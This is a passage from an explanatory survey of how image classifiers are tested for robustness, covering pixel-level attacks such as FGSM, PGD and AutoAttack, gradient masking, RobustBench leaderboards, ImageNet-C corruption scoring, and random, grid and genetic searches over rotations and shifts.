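When VeriVis checks its whole list without finding a violation, the proof covers only one picture and one implementation of the transformation. Another program may round differently, or fill the corners of a rotated picture with something other than black, and then the same angles produce different, untested pictures.

Interpolation makes the lists of pictures much longer. VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest grid point, but Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels, as the most common method. A pixel's value then changes gradually as the picture turns, and each change of a single level makes a new picture. Suppose that neighbouring pixels in a 224-pixel photograph differ by 10 levels on average. Over 4 degrees, a value that travels six pixels passes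 through about 60 levels, and 150,528 values together produce roughly nine million pictures instead of 95,496. At the speed of the VGG-19 test, checking them would take 19 hours for one photograph. Many programs also pass the interpolated values to the network without rounding them to whole levels. The number of pictures is then limited only by the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and is far too large to enumerate.

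Cohen and colleagues consider the exact set of rotated pictures intractable to compute, so they enclose it within bounds. Proofs did not yet cover interpolated rotation when VeriVis appeared. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) present their method in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* as the first to do so.

Some natural transformations also have too many versions to enumerate. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that for some properties the number of cases grows faster than any polynomial, or exponentially. For example, random noise that changes each value by up to 8 levels has exactly as many versions as the l-infinity ball of the same radius.

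Enumeration works best for transformations whose parameters are whole numbers from the start. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) enumerates whole-pixel shifts and square patches that cover part of the picture, and reports that a computer can do this in reasonable time. But combining transformations multiplies the number of cases. The 9 blurs, 200 brightness levels and 400 shifts in the VeriVis experiments make 720,000 combinations.

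## How is a norm ball searched for failures?

A tester can't try every member of a norm ball, so they have to pick some. Random draws miss most of the failures that an attack finds, as Robey and colleagues showed in their experiment. The same gap appears in a classifier that only computes a weighted sum, where a short calculation explains it.

### The worst distortion and a typical one

Suppose a classifier computes a single score,

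s(x) = w · x + b,

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Here w is a list of weights, one for each colour value, w · x is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. A distortion d changes the score by w · d. Within an l-infinity radius of ε, an attacker lowers the score most by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative weight. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the l1 norm) is the sum of the weights without their signs.

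In a small example, a picture has two values, x = (0.50, 0.40), and the classifier has weights w = (2, −3) and b = 0.3. The score is 1.00 − 1.20 + 0.30 = 0.10, so the answer is "cat". With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker lowers the first value by ε and raises the second by ε, which gives (0.469, 0.431). The score falls by 5ε, or about 0.16, to roughly −0.06, and the answer becomes "truck".

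Random noise usually has a smaller effect because some of its contributions raise the score while others lower it. If the noise added to each value is drawn independently and uniformly from −ε to ε, the change in the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3. For the two-value picture, the standard deviation is about 0.065, and roughly 7% of random draws push the score below zero, so fifty draws would probably find an error.

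The odds are far worse for a full-sized picture. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture have a weight of 1, the worst distortion shifts the score by 3,072ε, while the shift from random noise has a standard deviation of only 32ε. The worst-case shift is therefore 96 standard deviations. Fewer than one random draw in 10^21 reaches even a tenth of it.

The gap narrows when most of the weight is on a few values. With all the weight on one value, the worst case is only 1.7 standard deviations away. In the l2 ball, the worst case is about 55 standard deviations away however the weight is distributed. The worst distortion points against w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, while the change from a random distortion of the same length has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3072.

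### The fast gradient sign method

An attacker who knows w can write down the worst distortion without searching. A neural network has no single list of weights that applies to every picture, but the gradient of the loss gives the slope for each colour value at the current picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesised that networks are close enough to linear for these slopes to serve the same purpose. Their *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) computes

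x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

where g is the gradient of the loss at the original picture and sign(g) replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is zero). At radius 8/255, the attacker runs the network once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient. Each value then goes up by 8 levels if its slope is positive and down by 8 if it is negative, with a cut-off at black and white. In the two-value example, the loss for "cat" rises as the score falls, so the signs are (−1, +1), and FGSM finds exactly the worst distortion.

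Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the method on several networks. One of them, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

For the l2 norm, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, which gives x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖₂. With an l2 radius of 8/255 in the example, the change is about (−0.017, +0.026), and the score falls to −0.01. The value with the larger weight changes more, because the l2 norm lets the attacker concentrate the change where it has the most effect.

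A single step is exact only if the slopes stay the same across the ball. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet error rates under FGSM of around 63 to 69% for radii from 2 to 32 levels. A ball of radius 32 contains the whole ball of radius 2 and far more images, so a good search should find many more errors in it. FGSM gains little from the larger radius because it moves nearly every pixel value by the full radius and never tries smaller changes.

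### Projected gradient descent

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original picture or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current picture.
3. Take a step of length α. For l-infinity, add α · sign(g). For l2, add α · g/‖g‖₂.
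4. If the picture has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside. For l-infinity, cut off each value at ε above or below its original. For l2, shrink the total change d to length ε by multiplying it by ε/‖d‖₂.
5. Cut off any value below 0 or above 1.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the network now answers wrongly or the budget of steps has run out.

Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the l-infinity radius is 8 levels and each step is 2 levels. If the slope stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next step takes it to 106. For l2, suppose the radius is 5 and the total change to two values is (6, 8), which has length 10. The projection halves both numbers, to (3, 4).

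Short steps help where the loss curves. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel value increases by up to three levels, then falls. FGSM moves the value by eight levels in one step and overshoots the peak. PGD moves it to two levels and then four, where the slope is negative, so its next step goes back down.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term "robust accuracy" for accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size. It also warns that the result depends on the attack's settings. With too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, the attack misses errors and the same network gets a higher score. Researchers often repeat the attack from several random starting points so that it misses fewer errors.

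### Why gradients work well in a small ball

One backward pass gives the slopes for all 3,072 values, whereas measuring them by changing one value at a time would take 3,072 forward passes. The attacker can also use every slope in an l-infinity ball, because changing one value does not limit how far the others can move.

The slopes don't have to be accurate, either. In the example with 3,072 equal weights, suppose an attacker gets the right sign for only 60% of the values. The wrong 40% cancel two-thirds of the effect of the right 60%, leaving a fifth of the worst-case shift. That is still 19 standard deviations from the average shift caused by random noise.

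Researchers disagree about how close networks are to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output consists of many linear pieces and found that the output switches between pieces more often along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Melamed and colleagues present theoretical and experimental evidence that networks are almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples lie. The two findings are compatible, since a function can change slope slightly in many places and still rise steadily. A gradient attack needs only a steady rise in the loss. Rotations often lack one, because the loss can go up and down repeatedly as the angle changes.

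### When gradients mislead the search

PGD can fail because a network is robust or because the gradient is useless, and a tester who sees only the final accuracy can't tell which. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the picture enters the network. A tiny change to a value nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But a change of 8 levels can raise a value from 110 to 118, which moves the rounded value from 96 to 128. The harmful distortions may all still exist, but PGD can't use the gradient to find them.

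A change that leaves all of a network's answers the same can disable PGD. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and every other class 0. Multiplying all the scores by 20 doesn't affect which is highest, but the wrong classes now get probabilities of about e^−200, or 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, and the network looks robust to PGD although it makes the same errors as before.

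The usual terms are *gradient masking* for the general problem and *obfuscated gradients* for defences that cause it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, often because the defence contains an operation such as rounding.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary from one run to the next because the defence makes random changes to the picture or the network.
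- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* often occur when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over.

If a defence uses rounding, attackers can run it normally in the forward direction but compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence uses randomness, they can average the gradient over many runs.

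*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all from one conference, that claimed security against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper presented techniques to overcome them.

A *black-box* attacker can only submit pictures and read the output. A *white-box* attacker can do this and also see the whole network, including its gradients, so the white-box attack should be at least as strong. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) therefore calls it a strong indication of obfuscated gradients when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. A tester should be equally suspicious if random draws find errors that PGD misses, or if a larger radius doesn't produce more errors.

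A defence can pass such checks and still obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that five common symptoms of obfuscated gradients do not cover every case, though researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test. Their work concerns defences that add random noise inside the network.

### AutoAttack

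*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The first attack, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops improving and resumes from the best picture so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss, so it can still fail on a network with very large scores.

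The second, APGD-DLR, uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, where logits are a network's raw scores. In its basic form, the loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 20 multiplies both gaps by 20, so the ratio doesn't change. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that the standard version is *targeted*. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class at a time instead of accepting any error.

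The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest distortion that changes the network's answer, and succeeds if that distortion fits within the radius.

The last one, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it is not affected by rounding or huge scores in the gradient calculation. It changes a randomly placed square in the picture and keeps the change only if the scores move towards an error. Keeping the improvements makes this search far more effective than independent random draws. In the linear example, an attacker could start at any corner of the ball and reach the worst corner in 3,072 tries by flipping each value in turn and keeping the flips that lowered the score.

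Croce and Hein give two reasons for using several attacks. One attack may fail badly on some networks, but in their experience another always works. Also, two attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different pictures, so together they find more errors than either does alone.

Croce and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and a network from 2019 that gets 46 of them right. Simple PGD reduces its accuracy from 92% to 58%. APGD-CE breaks 19 of the 46 pictures, which leaves 54%, and an untargeted APGD-DLR breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 52%. The network's official score, from the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, is 59.53%, which is higher than 52% only because a sample of 50 pictures can easily be several points off.

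Agreement between the attacks is mild evidence against gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast training methods, reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% for its CIFAR-10 networks. FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two versions of APGD had missed, which the paper describes as consistent with no gradient masking.

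### Attacks for a particular defence

AutoAttack's settings are public and fixed, so a new defence can resist it, by design or by accident, without being robust. Croce and colleagues limit this problem in RobustBench by accepting only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each picture. They explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They also invite *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for one particular defence, and rank each network by the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved.

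Four entries on RobustBench each add a component to a network already on the list. Three use MeanSparse, which suppresses small deviations of the network's internal values from their averages. The fourth uses a block that solves a differential equation. All figures are for an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Added component | Data set | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
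|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each component appeared to raise the network's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. Under adaptive attacks, all four modified networks were slightly less accurate than the originals. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran APGD with BPDA. For the differential equation block, they attacked the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. Both attacks are simple, but AutoAttack doesn't include them.

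Restarting the same attacks more times sometimes finds more failures. The k-winners-take-all defence had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE, both components of AutoAttack, reduced this to 7.40%.

These scores all come from attacks, so they are upper estimates of worst-case accuracy, and how far they exceed the true value is usually unknown. One exception on RobustBench is a small network from 2020. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%, and a proof shows that it classifies 32.24% of the pictures correctly over the whole ball, which leaves at most 40 of the 10,000 test pictures undecided. No comparable proof exists for the leading networks.

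### The leading results in 2026

The table shows the 2026 leader in each of RobustBench's four norm-ball rankings. The CIFAR-10 l2 and ImageNet figures come from the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, and the other two come from the website.

| Data set | Norm and radius | Accuracy, unchanged pictures | Accuracy, worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
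| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

All four networks date from 2023 or 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) confirms that the first, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still led the CIFAR-10 l-infinity ranking in June 2026. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images, but attacks can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

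Scores in this ranking rose quickly at first. An undefended network scores 0%, and the network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2018 scores 44.04%. The best entry from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the best from 2023 scores 71.07%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 186 defended networks on the four lists and found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024.

Bunzel ranks the networks by AutoAttack score and therefore names the MeanSparse network, which scores 75.28%, the most robust on CIFAR-10. RobustBench ranks it second because the adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

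The lists also leave out some strong results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 74.97% and 86.06% for the two CIFAR-10 balls and 44.07% for CIFAR-100, all above the listed leaders. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% l-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack, from a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion pictures. These scores are probably close to what RobustBench would measure, but outsiders have had fewer chances to lower them with adaptive attacks.

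Making a network robust in the ball still lowers its accuracy on unchanged pictures. Bunzel compared each defended network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended networks were less accurate by 7.6 points in the CIFAR-10 l-infinity ranking and 3.5 points in the l2 ranking. These gaps are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a similar design, as no figure was available for the same one.

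### Automating the attacks

Several projects try to make attacks stronger, reduce the computation they need or make them easier to compare. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose a combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein had done by hand. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient attacks under the same limit on how many times each may run the network. It found bugs that kept many published attacks from finding better distortions, or from running at all. An attack can therefore do poorly because it has a bug, not only because the network is robust.

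The MALT attack improves the choice of target class. AutoAttack targets the incorrect classes with the highest scores, but a class with a lower score may be easier to reach if its score rises more steeply. MALT estimates which classes are closest by assuming that the network is nearly linear. It finds more errors than AutoAttack on several robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and runs more than five times as fast. The gains are small where AutoAttack was already thorough. MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under attack from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one picture in 10,000.

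*Auto-ART* (2026) automates the search for misleading gradients. Before the main attacks, the program runs several checks. One compares white-box with black-box results and flags differences above a set threshold.

Adaptive attacks are harder to automate because the attacker first has to understand the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write such attacks against 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified versions from a student course. An attack succeeded if it reduced the defended network's accuracy to less than half its original level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. In the paper's later conference version, the best combination of models broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. These results are for models from 2024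 and 2025.

Carlini and colleagues had the model work in four stages, which shows where the attempts failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run on a picture and return scores. It got gradients for 22 of them, took a useful FGSM step on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. Old software caused many of the early failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the programming library TensorFlow. In the last stage, the difficulty was obfuscated gradients. The model could take steps along the gradient, but when these did not cause a misclassification, it never found the right correction.

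## How are natural transformations sampled or searched?

A zoom or a rotation has only a few parameters, so testers have options that they don't have with a norm ball. They can apply the transformation at a few fixed strengths, draw parameter values at random, try every point on a grid, or run a search that uses earlier results to choose the next values. Gradient-based search works well inside a small norm ball but often works poorly for these transformations.

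### Fixed severity levels

The 15 corruptions and five severity levels of ImageNet-C, the test set by Hendrycks and Dietterich, give 75 changed versions of each photograph.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

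Each severity level is a setting in the program that produces the pictures, and YAMLE, a library that adapts the original code, lists these settings. For ImageNet-size photographs, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at level 1 and 0.38 at level 5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 and 97 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even the mildest noise therefore lies far outside the usual ImageNet ball of 4/255. The contrast corruption shrinks each pixel's difference from the picture's average to 40% of its original size at level 1 and 5% at level 5.

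Some corruptions are also partly random. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated the pictures once and published them, so every network is tested on the same clouds. They stored the pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a "noise" picture also has slight compression damage.

Zoom blur imitates a camera that moves rapidly towards an object. The program works as follows:

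1. Cut out the central part of the picture and enlarge it to the original size. Repeat this for a series of zoom factors.
2. Add all the enlarged copies to the original, pixel by pixel.
3. Divide by the number of pictures in the sum.

At level 5, the zoom factors run from 1.00 to 1.30 in steps of 0.03, so the program averages eleven zoomed copies with the original. A copy with zoom factor z shows, at distance r from the centre, what the original has at distance r/z. At the edge of a 224-pixel picture, 112 pixels from the centre, the average therefore mixes values from points 86 to 112 pixels out, a smear of 26 pixels. Ten pixels from the centre, the smear is only about two pixels long. At level 1, the largest enlargement is about 10%, and the smear at the edge is about 10 pixels. An ordinary zoom would use just one enlarged copy, which stays fairly sharp.

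### The mean corruption error

To score a network on one corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E is the tested network's error rate and A is AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, scores 76.7. This does not mean that it gets 76.7% of the pictures wrong, only that it makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

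A network's score can vary widely between corruptions, which the mean doesn't show. ResNet-50 scores 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted glass. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a mean of 104.4, close to AlexNet's, but scores 134 on JPEG compression. ResNet-18 has a better mean than VGG-19, at 84.7 against 88.9, but about a third of this lead comes from pixelation, and VGG-19 does better on fog and brightness.

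Adding up the errors at the five severity levels hides how they grow with severity. A network with error rates of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 70% gets the same score as one with 30% at every level, although the first breaks down suddenly. *SwordBench* (2026) measured such thresholds for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5, where the damage often obscures the object.

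Dividing by AlexNet's errors also affects how much each type of distortion counts. Suppose AlexNet gets 60% of brightened pictures wrong and 90% of noisy ones. Six extra percentage points of error then add 10 points to another network's brightness score but only 6.7 to its noise score. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the mCE and the plain average error, which avoids this problem. It also notes that researchers have prepared the pictures in slightly different ways, so small differences between scores from different papers may mean little.

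A network can improve its mCE by getting better at unchanged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts the error rate on unchanged pictures from every term in the formula, for both the tested network and AlexNet. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on unchanged pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Corruption reduced ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, so the whole improvement in mCE came from lower error on unchanged pictures. Some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

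An average over the 75 versions doesn't show how many photographs a network classifies correctly in all of them. Suppose a network is right on 80% of the pictures in each version. If it is right on the same photographs every time, its worst-case accuracy over the 75 versions is 80%. If its errors are spread so that it gets each photograph wrong in 15 versions, its worst-case accuracy is zero.

Five levels are also too few to catch a network's answer flipping back and forth between them. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore made a second test set, ImageNet-P, with sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph gradually zooms, turns, shifts or brightens. They count how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. ResNet-18's answer changed in 15.6% of the steps in the zoom sequences, or four to five times over 30 frames.

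Because the list of corruptions is public, developers could train on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to, since the score would overstate robustness to corruptions not on the list. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds. They supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, for tuning a network during development.

### Random draws

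Suppose a share p of the allowed parameter settings makes the network fail on a given picture. One random setting misses the failures with probability 1 − p, and k independent settings all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one failure in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of settings that fail | Found in 10 tries | Found in 100 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
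|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If the share of failing settings is the same, ten random tries are as likely to find a failure with six parameters as with one. Random sampling can work well for rotations because the share that cause failures is often much larger than it is for distortions in a norm ball.

By the same formula, if 299 random rotations of a picture cause no error, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the allowed rotations fail on that picture.

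### Gradient search, ten random tries and a grid

Engstrom and colleagues ran three searches over the same range of rotations and shifts. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the picture's width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for their 299-pixel ImageNet pictures. They filled the empty corners with black.

The gradient search adjusts the angle and the two shifts. Interpolated pixel values change gradually with the angle, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all three parameters. The search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range. The *worst-of-ten* search draws ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles spaced two degrees apart, for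 a total of 775 settings.

The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

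On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single randomly drawn transformation. Ten random draws did far more, with only ten runs of the network and no access to its internals. In a norm ball, by contrast, gradient attacks do far more damage than random draws. The gradient search had only one starting point, so restarting it would narrow the gap, but ten restarts would take hundreds of times as much computation as ten random draws.

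The share of failing settings varies widely between pictures. The CIFAR-10 network is right 60.93% of the time at a random setting. If every picture failed at the same share of settings, about 39%, only 0.7% of pictures would survive ten random draws. In fact 20.13% survived, and most of those still failed somewhere on the grid, so many pictures must have just a few harmful settings. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failures on the grid and also found that most pictures had a small number of harmful settings, while a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid settings.

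Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 66.17% when the grid contained only shifts and 24.71% when it contained only rotations. On ImageNet, accuracy was 60.42% with shifts and 44.98% with rotations.

Lost image content does not explain the failures. Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners, so Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas that kept the whole picture in view. They trained new networks on these pictures, and grid accuracy was 6.55% for CIFAR-10 and 15.38% for ImageNet.

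Even the grid can miss a harmful angle that falls between two grid points, because it is much coarser than the complete lists that VeriVis checks.

### Why the gradient fails

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures against angle and shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low, and the MNIST surfaces also had large flat areas where the slope can't guide a search. The harmful angles for an ImageNet picture often formed several intervals separated by harmless angles.

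Suppose the loss on a picture rises until 5 degrees, falls until 12 and then rises to a higher peak at 18, where the network makes an error. A gradient search that starts at 0 degrees climbs to 5 and stays there, because every small step away lowers the loss. It gets stuck even though 200 steps, each 1% of the range, are enough to cross the whole range twice. The grid tries 18 degrees, and a random draw may land near it.

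A pixel attack also faces an uneven loss surface, but it can change thousands of other values when one stops helping. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that with only three parameters, low local maxima become a serious obstacle. Having few parameters therefore makes grid search feasible but gradient-based search unreliable.

### Training against rotations

The same experiments also included networks trained in other ways. Some had *adversarial training*, which means training on pictures changed to cause errors, in this case by distortions from an l-infinity ball. Others trained on random rotations and shifts. Worst-of-ten training draws ten random settings for each picture at every step and uses the one with the highest loss. Each cell gives accuracy on unchanged pictures, then accuracy under the grid search.

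| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.31% / 26.02% | 92.62% / 2.80% | 75.96% / 31.42% |
| Against l-infinity attacks | 98.65% / 1.20% | 80.21% / 6.02% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.53% / 95.79% | 90.02% / 58.90% | 65.96% / 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 99.48% / 97.32% | 91.34% / 69.17% | 76.14% / 52.76% |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 99.42% / 97.88% | 91.00% / 71.15% | 74.64% / 50.23% |

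Training against pixel distortions gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the network much worse. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under the grid search by three points but lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by twelve. When Engstrom and colleagues applied a pixel attack on top of a rotation, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone.

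Random rotations during training helped greatly on the two sets of small pictures but hardly at all on ImageNet, where they also reduced accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten points. Worst-of-ten training raised the ImageNet grid accuracy by more than 21 points without reducing accuracy on unchanged pictures, but it made training about six times slower. A full grid search at every step would have found more damaging settings, but would have made training hundreds of times slower.

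Engstrom and colleagues gained a little more accuracy by having the network classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input image and taking the most frequent answer. Together with worst-of-ten training, this brought grid accuracy to about 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

The protection that training provides depends on small details of the transformation. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations with black corners scored 59.87% under a grid search with black corners, but only 40.55% when the corners were filled with a mirror image of the picture.

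### A genetic search

A grid with ten values for each of six parameters has a million points, and ten random draws cover very little of the range. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with *fuzzing*, a software testing method that runs a program on many slightly altered inputs to see whether any of them breaks it. Good fuzzers build on the alterations that have come closest to causing a failure.

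Their program, Sensei, looks for the most damaging version of each training picture. It combines rotation (up to 30 degrees), shifts (up to 10%), shear (up to 0.1), zoom (factors of 0.9 to 1.1), brightness (up to 32 levels either way) and contrast (factors of 0.8 to 1.2). For each picture, it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a population of random settings. Each is a list of numbers such as (rotation 1, shift 2, shear −0.15).
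2. Produce new settings from the old ones. A *mutation* changes one number at random. A *crossover* joins the first part of one list to the last part of another, so (1, 2, −0.15) and (−1, −3, 0.1) can give (1, −3, 0.1).
3. Discard any setting outside the allowed ranges.
4. Apply each new setting to the original picture, run the network and record the loss.
5. Train on the version with the highest loss, and keep the best settings as the population for the next pass through the training data.

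Starting from the original picture each time prevents the changes from accumulating until it is unrecognisable. The search needs no gradient, and a crossover can move it from one peak of the loss to another. It also keeps each picture's population from one pass to the next, whereas worst-of-ten training starts over on every pass.

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five data sets and measured the share of test pictures that each network classified correctly under every variant tried. Sensei used a population of ten, so it ran the network as often as worst-of-ten training did.

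| Training | Three transformations | Six transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.84% | 0.51% |
| One random variant | 65.75% | 43.76% |
| Worst of ten | 75.33% | 59.38% |
| Sensei | 79.89% | 65.99% |

The figures are averages, and those for six transformations leave out two networks that judge faces, which are sensitive to changes of colour. Sensei's lead over worst-of-ten training grew from 4.6 to 6.6 points with the number of transformations, which would be expected if guidance matters more in a larger space. The evidence for the search itself is indirect, because the table measures how well the networks learned from the variants, not how close each variant came to the worst one.

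The timing of the search also mattered, because a fixed set of harmful pictures goes out of date as the network changes. When Gao and colleagues trained a network, searched for harmful variants, and then retrained it on those, the CIFAR-10 average was 43.72%, compared with 70.70% for Sensei.

### Neuron coverage as a guide

Sensei uses the loss to decide which settings to keep. Many other testing programs use *neuron coverage*, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. A neuron is a small unit of a network that produces a single number for each picture. A set of test pictures covers a neuron if at least one of them pushes this number above a threshold. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers check that their tests run every line of the program. Counting lines is useless for a network because processing a single picture runs nearly all of the code. Neurons are harder to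 cover. With a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test pictures together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Huang and colleagues explain the rationale for such measures, which is that higher coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, leaving less room for undetected faults.

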